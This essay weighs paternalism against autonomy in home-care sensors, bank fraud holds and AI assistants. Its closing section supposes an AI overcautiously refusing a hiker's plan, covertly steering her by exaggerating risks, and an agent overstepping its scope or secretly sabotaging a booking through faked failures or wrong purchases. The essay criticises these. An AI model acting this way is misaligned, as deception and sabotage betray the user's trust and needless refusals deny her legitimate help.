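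Monitoring can also grow after someone agrees to a little of it. In *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will*, Łaszewska-Hellrigel (2026) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an older woman with early cognitive impairment accepts a door sensor, medication reminders and an alert for long inactivity, partly to reassure her daughter and stay out of an institution. Over the next few months, the provider adds software that classifies her behaviour as normal or abnormal, then night-time alerts and spoken prompts. Her daughter asks for a camera in the hallway. When the woman says she feels watched, she is told that her risk profile has worsened.

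Łaszewska-Hellrigel argues that consent to one function does not cover another, so each more intrusive step needs fresh consent. The woman's ability to consent may decline just as the requests multiply. That is a reason to explain each change more carefully and help her decide, but her agreement to a door sensor is still not agreement to a camera. Her first consent deserves scrutiny too. If her family told her that the only alternative was a care home, they may have made the same mistake as KK's assessors did when they compared the nursing home with a bungalow and too little help.

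In the other case, a man in hospital with severe respiratory failure understands his situation and calmly refuses invasive ventilation. An AI system rates his risk as very high and repeatedly prompts the staff to escalate treatment. The law still allows a competent adult to refuse, but a doctor who respects his refusal must now also explain why she didn't follow the alert, in a hospital that closely reviews delays. The notes may describe him as failing to comply with a recommended pathway. Like the nurse who forbids a walk for fear of blame, the doctor has a personal reason to choose the option that looks safer.

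The alert could still be useful to him. If he has underestimated how ill he is, he needs to know the prediction, what it is based on and how certain it is. Łaszewska-Hellrigel accepts that staff may consult such systems but objects to hospitals penalising them for honouring a refusal. She invented both cases from patterns in the literature, so they show how the pressure could build up but not how often it does.

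### The case for accepting monitoring

Keeping people away from AI can also be overprotective. Tanis and Lewis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk*, point out that people with cognitive disabilities have good reasons to be wary of it. Their combinations of characteristics are often rare, which makes them easier to identify in supposedly anonymous data, and fraudsters target them. Many of them and their caregivers therefore avoid AI services or refuse to share data, and so miss out on benefits such as speech recognition that adapts to unusual speech or an app that helps them travel alone. For Tanis and Lewis, the dignity of risk includes the freedom to accept a privacy risk in return for such benefits.

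They also propose an independent body to certify companies' data practices, much as LEED certifies buildings, so that people do not have to understand the technical details. A certificate could assure Irene that a company handles her data honestly, but it would not help her decide whether her son should see it.

Monitoring may even allow someone to live alone. A daughter interviewed for *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* said that sensors enabled her father to go on living alone, although his dementia was rapidly getting worse and he refused all home care. Staff, relatives and users in the same evaluation described shorter waits on the floor after falls and less need for visits, but they also found that the new data sometimes raised new worries. For a man who cannot bear strangers in his house, sensors may be the least intrusive help available. He should still have a say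 in their use, because someone who turns carers away to protect his privacy may dislike being tracked just as much.

Fewer visits are not always a benefit. A sensor that replaces a lonely woman's only visitor may save the service money but leave her worse off. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues (2026) object that current approaches to AI in this field mostly aim to solve problems such as staff shortages. They want these approaches to start from the values of care instead.

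The best test of whether technology keeps people at home is a randomised trial called ATTILA. *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* describes its plan to follow 500 people with dementia or significant cognitive impairment for 104 weeks. One group could receive a full range of devices and response services. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* explains that the other group could receive only basic equipment: an unmonitored smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm. *Stakeholder’s experiences of living and caring in technology-rich supported living environments* reports that the fuller package did not necessarily keep people at home for longer.

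That doesn't prove the daughter wrong, because the comparison group also had some technology, people often received devices that differed from what their assessors had recommended, and an average can hide a few people who benefited greatly. But a provider who tells Irene that a camera will keep her out of a care home is making a promise that ATTILA's findings don't support.

### Alerts, off switches and changing needs

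Alerts about Irene should normally go to her first. When the back door opens at night, a speaker could ask whether she is all right and give her two minutes to answer before it contacts anyone. If she falls and then is silent, the system should immediately alert a neighbour who can reach her quickly. It need not report changes in her sleep to anyone unless she agrees. People also care how such reports describe them. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) quotes an older person who wanted AI agents "to tell whoever that I'm a happy person".

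An also reports that older people wanted to be able to disable reminders, turn a system off and control what it shares with their doctors. People who understand what the off switch does should be able to use it without a relative's permission, and it has to be in their home, not just in a son's or daughter's app. If they might forget to turn the system back on, the pause can end automatically after a few hours. When someone no longer understands what the switch does, another person may have to decide for them. The decision-maker should still remove whatever the user dislikes and does not need, perhaps taking down the camera but keeping the fall alarm.

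Meng and colleagues suggest that software could adjust its safeguards to signs of confusion, fatigue or frustration, with advice from clinicians, and relax them for people who show sound judgment in minor decisions. This would help the man who was too tired for more questions. Using such signs to take decisions away from people would be dangerous, because slow typing can be a sign of arthritis rather than confusion. Software that tightened its controls because a user typed slowly would in effect be assessing her capacity without telling her, and she could not challenge the result. Automatic changes should therefore only make a system easier to use or less restrictive. Before anyone takes a decision away from a user, a person should talk to her and record her reasons.

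Irene can settle some of this in advance. While she is well enough, she might agree that her son will get door alerts once she has twice been unable to find her way home, and rule out a camera in the bathroom. For changes she did not foresee, the provider should ask her again, as Łaszewska-Hellrigel proposes, and name someone she can complain to. Any added monitoring should also have an end date, since people sometimes recover. If her family puts up a camera while an infection has left her confused, they should take it down when the confusion clears.

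Eventually she may be unable to discuss any of it, but her behaviour can still show what she wants. If she pulls off a sensor vest every evening or hangs a tea towel over the camera, carers should treat that as an objection and look for another way to keep her safe. They should pay the same attention when she stops doing something. If the sensor that reported her trips to the garden shows that they have ended, her son should find out why before he takes it as good news.

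## AI that stops or delays payments

A bank's fraud software can directly stop a customer from making a payment, whereas the sensors in Irene's house report on her but don't lock the back door. If a payment looks suspicious, the software can warn the customer, hold the money while a member of staff phones her, or refuse to send it.

Much of this software targets authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send the money herself. British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. Blocking a stolen card stops only the thief, but to protect a customer from a push payment scam, the bank has to overrule her, because she wants the payment to go through.

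### From a score to a blocked payment

Suppose Pauline, who is 68, tries to send £8,000 to a fraudster she met online six weeks ago. The fraudster is posing as Mark, an engineer who says he is stranded on an oil rig and needs the money to get home.

The bank's software collects facts about the payment, such as whether Pauline has paid this account before, how the amount compares with her usual spending, and whether the name she typed matches the name on the account. A model then combines these facts into a score, which the bank can treat as an estimate of how likely fraud is. The model gets its weights from past payments, some of which customers later reported as scams. But in a survey that Frontier Economics cites, only half of victims sought reimbursement, so a model trained on claims would count many successful scams as legitimate payments.

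The bank chooses the scores at which it will act. It might show a warning screen at 1 percent, ask questions at 5 percent, and hold the payment and phone the customer at 20 percent. Frontier Economics found that some firms had moved away from simple limits on payment size towards checks that also depend on the type of scam and the customer's risk. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff phone customers to try to get them to reconsider, which the industry calls "breaking the spell".

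Pauline's payment would probably score high, because it is large and goes to someone new. The £20,000 that the retired accountant gave to a man he met at a bus stop probably would too. The model measures how closely a payment resembles past frauds, and a reckless gift can look exactly like a scam until someone asks the customer about it.

### Eleven honest payments for every fraud

Most of the payments that even an accurate model stops are honest, because fraud is rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model stops 90 percent of the fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and lets through 99 percent of the honest ones (its specificity). It would stop 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones.

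- Of the 1,000 frauds, it stops 900.
- Of the 999,000 honest payments, it stops 1 percent, or 9,990.

The bank therefore stops about 11 honest payments for each fraud it catches. If only one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, the same model would stop about 111 honest payments for each fraud it caught. In the original example, raising the specificity to 99.9 percent would reduce the ratio to about one to one, so a small improvement in accuracy can spare thousands of customers a wrongly stopped payment.

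Whether it is acceptable to delay 11 honest payments for each fraud stopped depends on how much a delay costs. Frontier Economics quotes industry figures of almost half a million of these scams in 2025, worth £460.9 million, or a little over £900 each. Stopping 900 of them would therefore save about £810,000, which is £81 for every honest payment delayed. Most people would lose much less than that by waiting two hours to pay a builder, but missing the deadline on a house purchase can cost far more.

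The calculation assumes that holding a payment always prevents the fraud, but some victims insist on paying. Suppose staff phone all 10,890 customers, persuade 600 of the 900 victims to cancel, and clear all but 500 of the genuine payments. That leaves 300 victims and 500 other customers who still want to pay. If the bank refused all 800, it would stop 300 more frauds but overrule 500 people who were not being defrauded. Insistence is poor evidence that a customer is being deceived, because customers making genuine payments insist too.

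### The customer who has heard the warning

Before anyone warns her, Pauline is like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge. She lacks a fact that would change her mind, so holding her payment is soft paternalism. The accountant already knew he was giving money to a near stranger, so only hard paternalism could justify stopping him. The same goes for a woman who puts her savings into her cousin's restaurant after reading the accounts and seeing that it will probably fail. Her bank may tell her she is making a mistake, but it should then send the money.

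Suppose the bank tells Pauline that Mark is a fraud, and she replies that Mark told her the bank would say so. The case for stepping in still holds, although on one view she is now informed and the decision is hers. She has heard the fact but does not believe it, like Conly's man who is sure that the antifreeze is a sports drink. She wants to bring Mark home, and the payment cannot do that because Mark does not exist, so stopping her still serves an aim she already has.

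A bank could misuse that argument against any customer who disagrees with its staff. The argument should apply only when the disagreement is about a fact that the bank can support with evidence, such as that Mark's photograph belongs to a dentist in Ohio. It should not apply to forecasts. A customer who thinks a cryptocurrency will double in value may be foolish, but he has the same facts as the bank.

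The fact also has to matter to the customer. Staff could ask Pauline what she would do if Mark turned out not to exist. If she says she would keep the money, her choice depends on the lie. But if she says that she has suspected it for weeks, that his nightly calls are the best part of her day and that she can afford them, she is knowingly paying for company. Soft paternalism then no longer gives the bank a reason to refuse the payment for her own good. The bank could still object on the grounds of harm to others, because her money will help a criminal rob other people.

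### Britain: the bank decides, within days

Courts in Britain have treated a deceived customer's instruction as her own. In 2018, criminals tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2023). The fraudster had posed as an official of the Financial Conduct Authority working with the National Crime Agency (UK Supreme Court, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, 2023). Philipp argued that Barclays should not have followed her instructions while it had reasonable grounds to think they were part of an attempt to take her money.

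An earlier case, *Quincecare*, had recognised a duty of this kind when the instruction comes from someone acting for the customer, such as a dishonest company director. The Supreme Court refused to extend it to instructions that customers give themselves. Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court decision in Barclays v Philipp* describes carrying out those instructions as the bank's primary duty. According to Egalegal's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC [2023] UKSC 25*, the bank might have had a right to disobey, but it had no duty to. The court let Philipp pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money, according to Travers Smith.

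The ruling protects customers' authority over their money, but it left a bank with little legal reason to use any right it had to refuse a payment. The government has since given banks more time and a financial reason to step in. Under regulations in force since 30 October 2024, a bank may delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024), and it must need more time to question the customer or somebody else. The bank can then delay the payment for up to a further 72 hours (CMS, *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*), but no longer than necessary. The minister responsible hoped that this would give banks and police time to "break the fraudster's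 spell" (quoted in EMM Legal, *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*).

The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance requires suspicion to have an "objective factual foundation", according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document on “reasonable grounds”*. A score from a model like the one above would be weak evidence, since 11 of every 12 payments it flags are legitimate. A bank would have a stronger basis for suspicion if it also knew, for example, that other customers had reported the receiving account.

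Pauline can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the delay will probably be over before anyone rules on it. Three or four days may be enough to expose a caller who pretends to be from the police and needs the victim to act quickly, but Mark has had six weeks to win Pauline's trust and can easily wait until Monday.

### Singapore: the police decide, for up to six months

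Singapore has a law for customers like Pauline. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, is aimed at victims who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are (Chua, 2025, *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore*). Before the Act, the police could not stop them from sending money (Dawn, 2025, *Singapore anti-scam law allows police to seize bank accounts*).

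A police officer may now order banks to restrict someone's accounts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the officer must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one, and that the order is necessary to protect her. The officer may consider what her family says, and should issue an order only after other attempts to convince her have failed.

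The order blocks transfers, cash machines and credit, and by default it goes to all seven of the country's major retail banks, so Pauline could not switch to another of them. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, up to a total of 180 days. She would have to apply to the police for money to live on or to pay her bills. She or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

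This law handles the warned victim more directly than Britain's does. A person looks at the facts of her case, and a relative has time to talk to her. Its weakness is that appeals against police decisions go to the head of the police. An officer may also face more criticism for wrongly letting a victim lose her savings than for needlessly restricting a woman's payments for a month, and an independent tribunal would be a better check on that incentive to restrict.

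In September 2026, Singapore's parliament passed another law, the *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). It lets police order companies to disable suspected scam accounts for up to 30 days, with one extension of up to another 30. An order can cover every account that meets set conditions, such as a certain number of transactions in a given period. The orders are meant for scammers' accounts, but the arithmetic of false alarms applies to them too. Members of parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

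### The United States: the brokerage firm decides, for up to 11 weeks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, sets rules for American brokerage firms. Its *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* allows, but does not require, a firm to hold a withdrawal or a trade when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer financially. Such exploitation includes getting control of the customer's money through deception. The rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

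A hold can last 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Within two business days of starting the hold, the firm must give the reason to everyone authorised to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, a person the firm may contact about the account, unless it suspects that person of the exploitation.

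| | British payment delay | Singaporean restriction order | FINRA Rule 2165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank | A police officer | The brokerage firm |
| Whom it covers | Any payer whom someone else may have deceived | Anyone the police believe will pay a scammer | People aged 65 or over, and impaired adults |
| Longest duration | The next business day plus 72 hours | 180 days | 55 business days |
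| How the customer can object | Complain to the bank, then to the ombudsman | Appeal to the Commissioner of Police | The rule sets out no appeal, but a regulator or court can end the hold |

None of the three gives Pauline a quick hearing before someone independent. That matters little when a payment is delayed for a few hours, but a great deal once the delay has lasted a month. Banks could still impose short holds on their own but need an outsider's approval for longer ones.

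### Whether warnings and delays work

Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, when British banks had to start reimbursing victims. The value of scams fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. Banks had meanwhile added models, warning screens, holds and phone calls. One firm that had introduced most of these said its losses were around half its own forecast.

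The duty applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relied partly on interviews and partly on a pattern in the figures. The five firms whose customers had sent the largest share of their money to fraudsters cut that share by 43 to 88 percent, while results at the five with the lowest shares ranged from a 36 percent fall to a 64 percent rise. This pattern supports the policy less than it seems to, because firms that have an unusually bad or good year tend to be closer to average the next year whatever they do.

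The study also cannot show whether a phone call works better than a warning screen, because firms changed many things at once. It measured the value only of scams that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, and romance scams are slow too. The evidence is therefore weakest for people like Pauline, who have had time to build up trust in the fraudster and may be among the hardest to convince.

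Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the duty doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase more than half the size of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the duty began. Frontier Economics still judged that consumers were better off overall, which seems right if the measured fall is real.

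### Honest customers and older customers

Nobody knows how many genuine payments British banks delay. Firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on false alarms or on how many payments they held. One said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", while another said it now held fewer genuine payments than at first. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, but people whose payments are held for only a few hours are unlikely to complain.

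Some wrong decisions do serious harm. If a bank holds a business's payment, the business may be unable to pay its staff. A consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking, so a frozen account was much more than an inconvenience for her. Another customer reportedly lost access to online banking after a £13 purchase, though that may have been an isolated error.

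Frontier Economics estimated the policy's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting firms' extra costs from the fall in fraud. The estimate did not include a monetary value for honest customers' time and trouble. If each delay cost an honest customer £10, 1.7 million delays a year would cancel out the lower figure. Publishing how many honest payments are held, and for how long, would show whether this is a realistic concern.

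Some customers face these delays more often than others. One firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrated on customers likely to fall for scams, including "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". Considering a large balance is sensible, since its owner has more to lose, but considering age is harder to defend. Suppose a bank holds 3 percent of honest payments by customers over 70 and 1 percent of those by everyone else. A careful woman of 75 is then three times as likely to have to explain an honest payment as a careless man of 40. Asking whether the bank would hold the same payment from a 30-year-old with the same balance and habits can expose prejudice here, as a similar comparison did with the bath alarm.

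Age might still help to predict particular scams. If so, the bank could use it to choose which warning to show, since a warning delays an honest customer by a few seconds, but require other evidence before it holds her money.

FINRA's rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, including a retired judge with no sign of impairment, whereas English law would presume that she can decide for herself. FINRA (2026) has proposed a separate "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age, which would make short delays fairer. But it also wants to raise the maximum hold on older and impaired customers from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, where the authorities need more time. It filed both proposals with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026. An industry group had already warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews'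 *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

Another trade association, SIFMA (2026), objected to making firms notify a trusted contact about every suspected fraud, even when they have found no sign that the client is vulnerable. It wanted notification in those cases to be optional. Firms have their own reasons to want fewer obligations, but the customer's privacy is also a reason to make notification optional. Pauline, for example, may have good reasons for not wanting her sister to hear about Mark.

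### Who pays for the mistake

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 a claim. They may deduct up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half the refund. The scheme does not cover payments abroad, so it would not have helped Philipp.

By Frontier Economics' measure, victims recovered 65 percent of their losses after the change, up from 54 percent. The PSR's (2026) figure is higher, at 88 percent up to March 2026, because it excludes claims that the scheme does not cover.

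The duty to reimburse changes what a bank stands to lose. Suppose a bank puts the chance that a £5,000 payment is a scam at 10 percent. If it sends the money, it loses £250 on average, which is a tenth of its half of the refund. If it refuses, it loses almost nothing unless the customer is annoyed enough to leave. There is a 90 percent chance that it has blocked an honest payment, but most of the harm falls on the customer. Without the duty, the bank has an incentive to send the money, because it can leave the loss with the victim. In 2023, banks that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses, while most of those outside it refunded 17 percent.

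Frontier Economics' interviews suggest that the incentive works. One firm thought the whole industry had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out". But the same incentive can make banks as defensive as some carers. It does not explain every restriction. One firm limited the value of cryptocurrency and international payments, although the duty does not cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

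Reimbursement might also make customers careless. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, noting that firms rejected only about 3 percent of claims because the customer had taken too little care. That figure is weak evidence, because firms said the standard was hard to apply, and one firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims while others never used it. There is better evidence against a change in behavior in a January 2025 survey, in which only 24 percent of consumers knew about the policy. Customers could still become less careful as more of them learn about it.

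The duty rightly excludes bad bargains. The bank owes nothing to the accountant if he comes to regret his gift, or to the woman who backed her cousin's restaurant. If banks had to refund such choices, they would have a reason to vet every investment and gift their customers make, and would end up practising hard paternalism to protect their own money.

Pauline's case is less clear, because the bank warned her. British customers are expected to take relevant warnings into account, and a bank may refuse to refund someone who did not, although customers it identifies as vulnerable have more protection. It seems fair not to make the bank refund her, though she ignored the warning because of the same lie that made her pay. But if the bank must refund her, its safest course is to block every payment it doubts, including those of the 500 honest customers who insisted.

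A bank could let a customer make the payment if she hears its evidence, waits a day, and then signs a waiver accepting the loss if the payment turns out to be a scam. Honest customers could get their payments through, and the bank would have no financial reason to stop them. But Mark would tell Pauline to sign, and she would be no better informed when she signed than when she tried to pay. A waiver is fairer for a customer who can show independent evidence that the payee is real, such as having met the builder at her house. The PSR could consider such an exception in its review of the scheme. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

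Customers can also choose a delay before a fraudster reaches them. A year before she met Mark, Pauline could have told her bank to hold any payment over £1,000 to a new person for three days, and to phone her sister if she then insisted on paying. Like the gambler who excludes himself, she would be asking others to resist her later. The bank could then rely on her own instruction, and customers who never asked for such a delay would not face one.

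## AI assistants asked to help with a risky choice

A bank can hold Pauline's money, but an AI assistant that answers questions usually has no such power over its users. It can help them, decline to help or mislead them. Suppose Leila, who is 38 and has walked in the hills every summer for ten years, wants to cross a snowy mountain ridge alone in January. She has never used crampons or an ice axe. She asks an assistant for a route, a timetable and a packing list. The trip is legal and the danger is mostly to her, so her choice is at worst imprudent.

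### Four possible answers

| Answer | What Leila gets | What she knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No plan | That she must look elsewhere |
| Warn and help | The plan and a frank account of its dangers | What could go wrong, and how to reduce the risk |
| Help in silence | The plan alone | Only the dangers she already knew about |
| Steer without saying so | A plan slanted to put her off | Less than she thinks |

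If the assistant refuses to help, Leila can still make the decision herself, but she may find the refusal patronising, like the man in Quong's example whose friend refused, for the man's own good, to lend him money.

Helping a hiker without mentioning dangers can leave her like Mill's man, who starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, even if silence looks more respectful. If she plans to come down at five and the sun sets at four, the assistant could correct the mistake in one sentence. Silence makes sense only about dangers she has shown she understands. If she writes that she has read the avalanche forecast and wants no lecture, the assistant should not mention avalanches unless the forecast has changed.

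A useful warning is specific enough for her to act on, such as "the north side will probably still be icy at noon, and you haven't used crampons" rather than "winter hiking can be dangerous." The assistant can then suggest that she take a day's training, set a time to turn back, and ask a friend to raise the alarm if she doesn't phone. She can turn down any of these suggestions and still get her route.

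An assistant could also put Leila off by exaggerating the avalanche risk, or by leaving out the hut that makes the crossing feasible. That would distort her judgment as Tina's misleading remarks distorted Ursula's. It would also prevent Leila from correcting the assistant's errors, such as an assumption that she knows nothing about snow when she has skied since childhood. Listing an easier walk first is not deceptive in itself, since any list needs an order, but the assistant should be able to give its reason openly.

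Refusal may not keep people safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people like Leila ask for help. If the assistant refuses, 3,000 give up and 7,000 go anyway, with a poor plan. Two percent of those who go have a serious accident, for a total of 140 accidents. If the assistant warns them and helps, only 1,500 give up, but a better plan halves the risk for the other 8,500, so there are 85 accidents. Refusal would lead to fewer accidents only if more than 57.5 percent of people gave up. But the result depends on how much the plan reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, helping would lead to 153 accidents, and refusal would be safer.

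### OpenAI's rules for adults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its first general principle is to maximise users' autonomy as far as this is safe and feasible. It ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build products on its models, and from users. Nobody can override root rules, most of which prohibit actions such as contributing to catastrophes or causing direct physical harm to people. Guidelines rank lowest, and even a hint from the user can override them. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic".

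Under these rules, a model should follow a user's instructions unless they fall into specific categories where it should refuse or limit its answer. A winter hike does not obviously belong to any of them, since any harm would come through Leila's own decision to go. OpenAI also wants its models to give people the information they need for informed decisions, and promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It says it will not let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. These commitments favour warning Leila and then helping her over secretly steering her.

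Those passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to these principles. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to Leila's request, because she might wrongly believe that poles mark the path in winter, and an assistant that cannot see the snow should not imply that it knows the conditions.

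Self-harm is an exception to the principle that an assistant should do what the user asks. OpenAI lists instructions for self-harm as an example of help that could cause harm, and in October 2025 it extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania. The assistant should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful beliefs. If Leila wrote that she had not slept for three nights and that the mountain was calling her, the assistant should respond to that before discussing crampons.

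Ambiguous remarks are harder to handle. "I don't much care if I come back" could be a suicidal thought or a joke about her job. Treating every such remark as a crisis would insult many people, but someone could die if the assistant ignores one. The assistant can ask what she meant and whether she is thinking of killing herself, which takes only a few seconds to clear up if she was joking. If she is thinking of suicide, the decision to go is no longer an ordinary decision about a risky hobby, and the assistant should withhold the route and help her reach someone who can support her.

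### One assistant for millions of people

Refusing to help someone do something is normally different from preventing them from doing it, as with the printer who turned away the racist party's leaflets. An assistant that refuses to help Leila has not interfered with her, because she can still open a guidebook, ask a mountaineering club or try a different assistant.

Her position changes if the assistant controls something she needs. Suppose the only hut on the ridge takes bookings only through an assistant that turns away people without winter experience. The hut's owners may have good reasons for this rule, but they cannot defend the refusal as merely declining to help, because it prevents Leila from staying there. A blind hiker who relies on an assistant to describe maps has a similar complaint. Like the man who needed his carer to write his letter, the hiker needs a claim to assistance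 as well as a claim against interference.

OpenAI relies partly on competition to prevent overprotection. It gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This is plausible for hiking apps, since Leila can switch to another one in a minute. Competition offers little protection to a care home resident whose provider chose the app, or to anyone who must use a public authority's booking system.

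Control over access to help matters more than the number of users. A million refusals don't necessarily interfere with anyone if each person has another good source of help. But if most people rely on a few assistants with similar rules, those other sources may decline. Guidebooks may go out of print, for example, and hiking forums may lose members.

An assistant also repeats its errors across conversations. A mountain guide who underestimates women may misjudge a few dozen clients a year, but an assistant with the same bias could misjudge every woman who asks it for a route. Each woman sees only her own conversation, so she cannot tell that the assistant gave men a route. The company can compare the answers, so unlike an individual guide, it has a responsibility to look for such patterns.

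One aim of OpenAI's rules is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. That is legitimate, but OpenAI, like the manager of Margaret's care home, should not describe a restriction that protects the company as one that is good for the user.

### An agent told to book the trip

According to OpenAI's release notes, some agents can now make purchases with a card stored in a digital wallet, but a user's approval does not by itself confirm an order. Suppose Leila tells such an agent to buy crampons and a train ticket and to reserve the last bunk in the hut, and the agent judges that the trip is a mistake.

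According to OpenAI, an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, including the permitted actions and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. These rules restrain agents that do too much, including those that meddle to protect the user. An agent that added rescue insurance, hired a guide or emailed Leila's sister would exceed its instructions, even if these steps were sensible. It should suggest them and let her choose.

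If the agent has doubts, it can offer her an option that is easier to reverse. It might point out that a refundable ticket costs £12 more and ask which she wants. It could also state its objection once and ask her to confirm before it pays. Confirming takes only ten seconds, but holding the booking until morning "so that she can think" might lose her the bunk.

The timing of a refusal matters more for an agent than for an adviser. If the agent declines at once, Leila can book a bunk herself in five minutes. If it accepts the task and then quietly drops it, she may find out only when the hut is full. She would have had a bunk if she had never used the agent, so the agent has interfered with her plans. Pretending that the payment failed, or deliberately ordering crampons that don't fit, would be sabotage as well as deception.

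New information can justify a pause. If the avalanche warning rises to its highest level while the agent is comparing trains, it should tell her before spending any more of her money. If she understands the warning and still wants the ticket, the agent should normally buy it, since she might use it to visit the valley and can still turn back at the foot of the ridge. An ordinary bad purchase calls for even less interruption, so the agent can mention that the same jacket is £80 cheaper elsewhere and then buy the one she asked for.

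### Separate rules for teenagers

The answer would change if Leila were 15. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, teenagers' safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals, and the assistant should not condescend to them or treat them as adults. It should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or help conceal harm. It should also offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults.

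The phrase "dangerous activities" could cover much of growing up. Perske's claim that overprotection stunts development applies especially well to teenagers, who have years ahead to use what they learn. Under a sensible reading of the rule, the assistant would decline to help a 15-year-old plan a solo crossing of the ridge but would help her plan a snowy walk with an experienced adult. It could also teach her to read an avalanche forecast.

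In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate version of the chatbot with default safeguards in areas that include self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. OpenAI automatically moves users into it if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive notifications in limited high-risk situations. OpenAI was adding notifications about eating disorders, with limits on what it shares with parents.

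Some adults will get the teenage version by mistake. When OpenAI announced the principles, it said it would apply the under-18 rules whenever it was not confident of someone's age, and would give adults ways to verify theirs. If its software wrongly classed 1 percent of adults as possible minors, a million of every 100 million adult users would have to prove their age to get the ordinary version. This would be a nuisance for Leila. An adult with an intellectual disability might be more likely to be misclassified because they write simply, and might also find it harder to prove their age. OpenAI should check whether this happens, because Perske was protesting against the insult of treating disabled adults as children.

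### Tests of 25 models

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, and other companies' models may behave differently. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, on six behaviours that they think support people's ability to shape their own future. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate simulated requests and screen them for quality, and kept 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each answer by starting from ten points and deducting for each fault.

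| Behaviour | Average score | What it might mean for Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | Asking whether she has walked on snow before |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% | Accepting that she wants to be alone |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | Telling her she has the sunset time wrong |
| Deferring important decisions | 39.2% | Leaving it to her whether to go |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | Helping her work out a safe timetable herself |
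| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% | Declining to become her "climbing partner" |

The test of value manipulation comes closest to measuring paternalism. Each simulated user cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and faced a decision in which that value conflicted with a conventional benefit such as money. Models scored well if they accepted the odd value and worked with it. Meta's models averaged 56.2 percent, while Anthropic's averaged 25.1 percent, the lowest of any developer.

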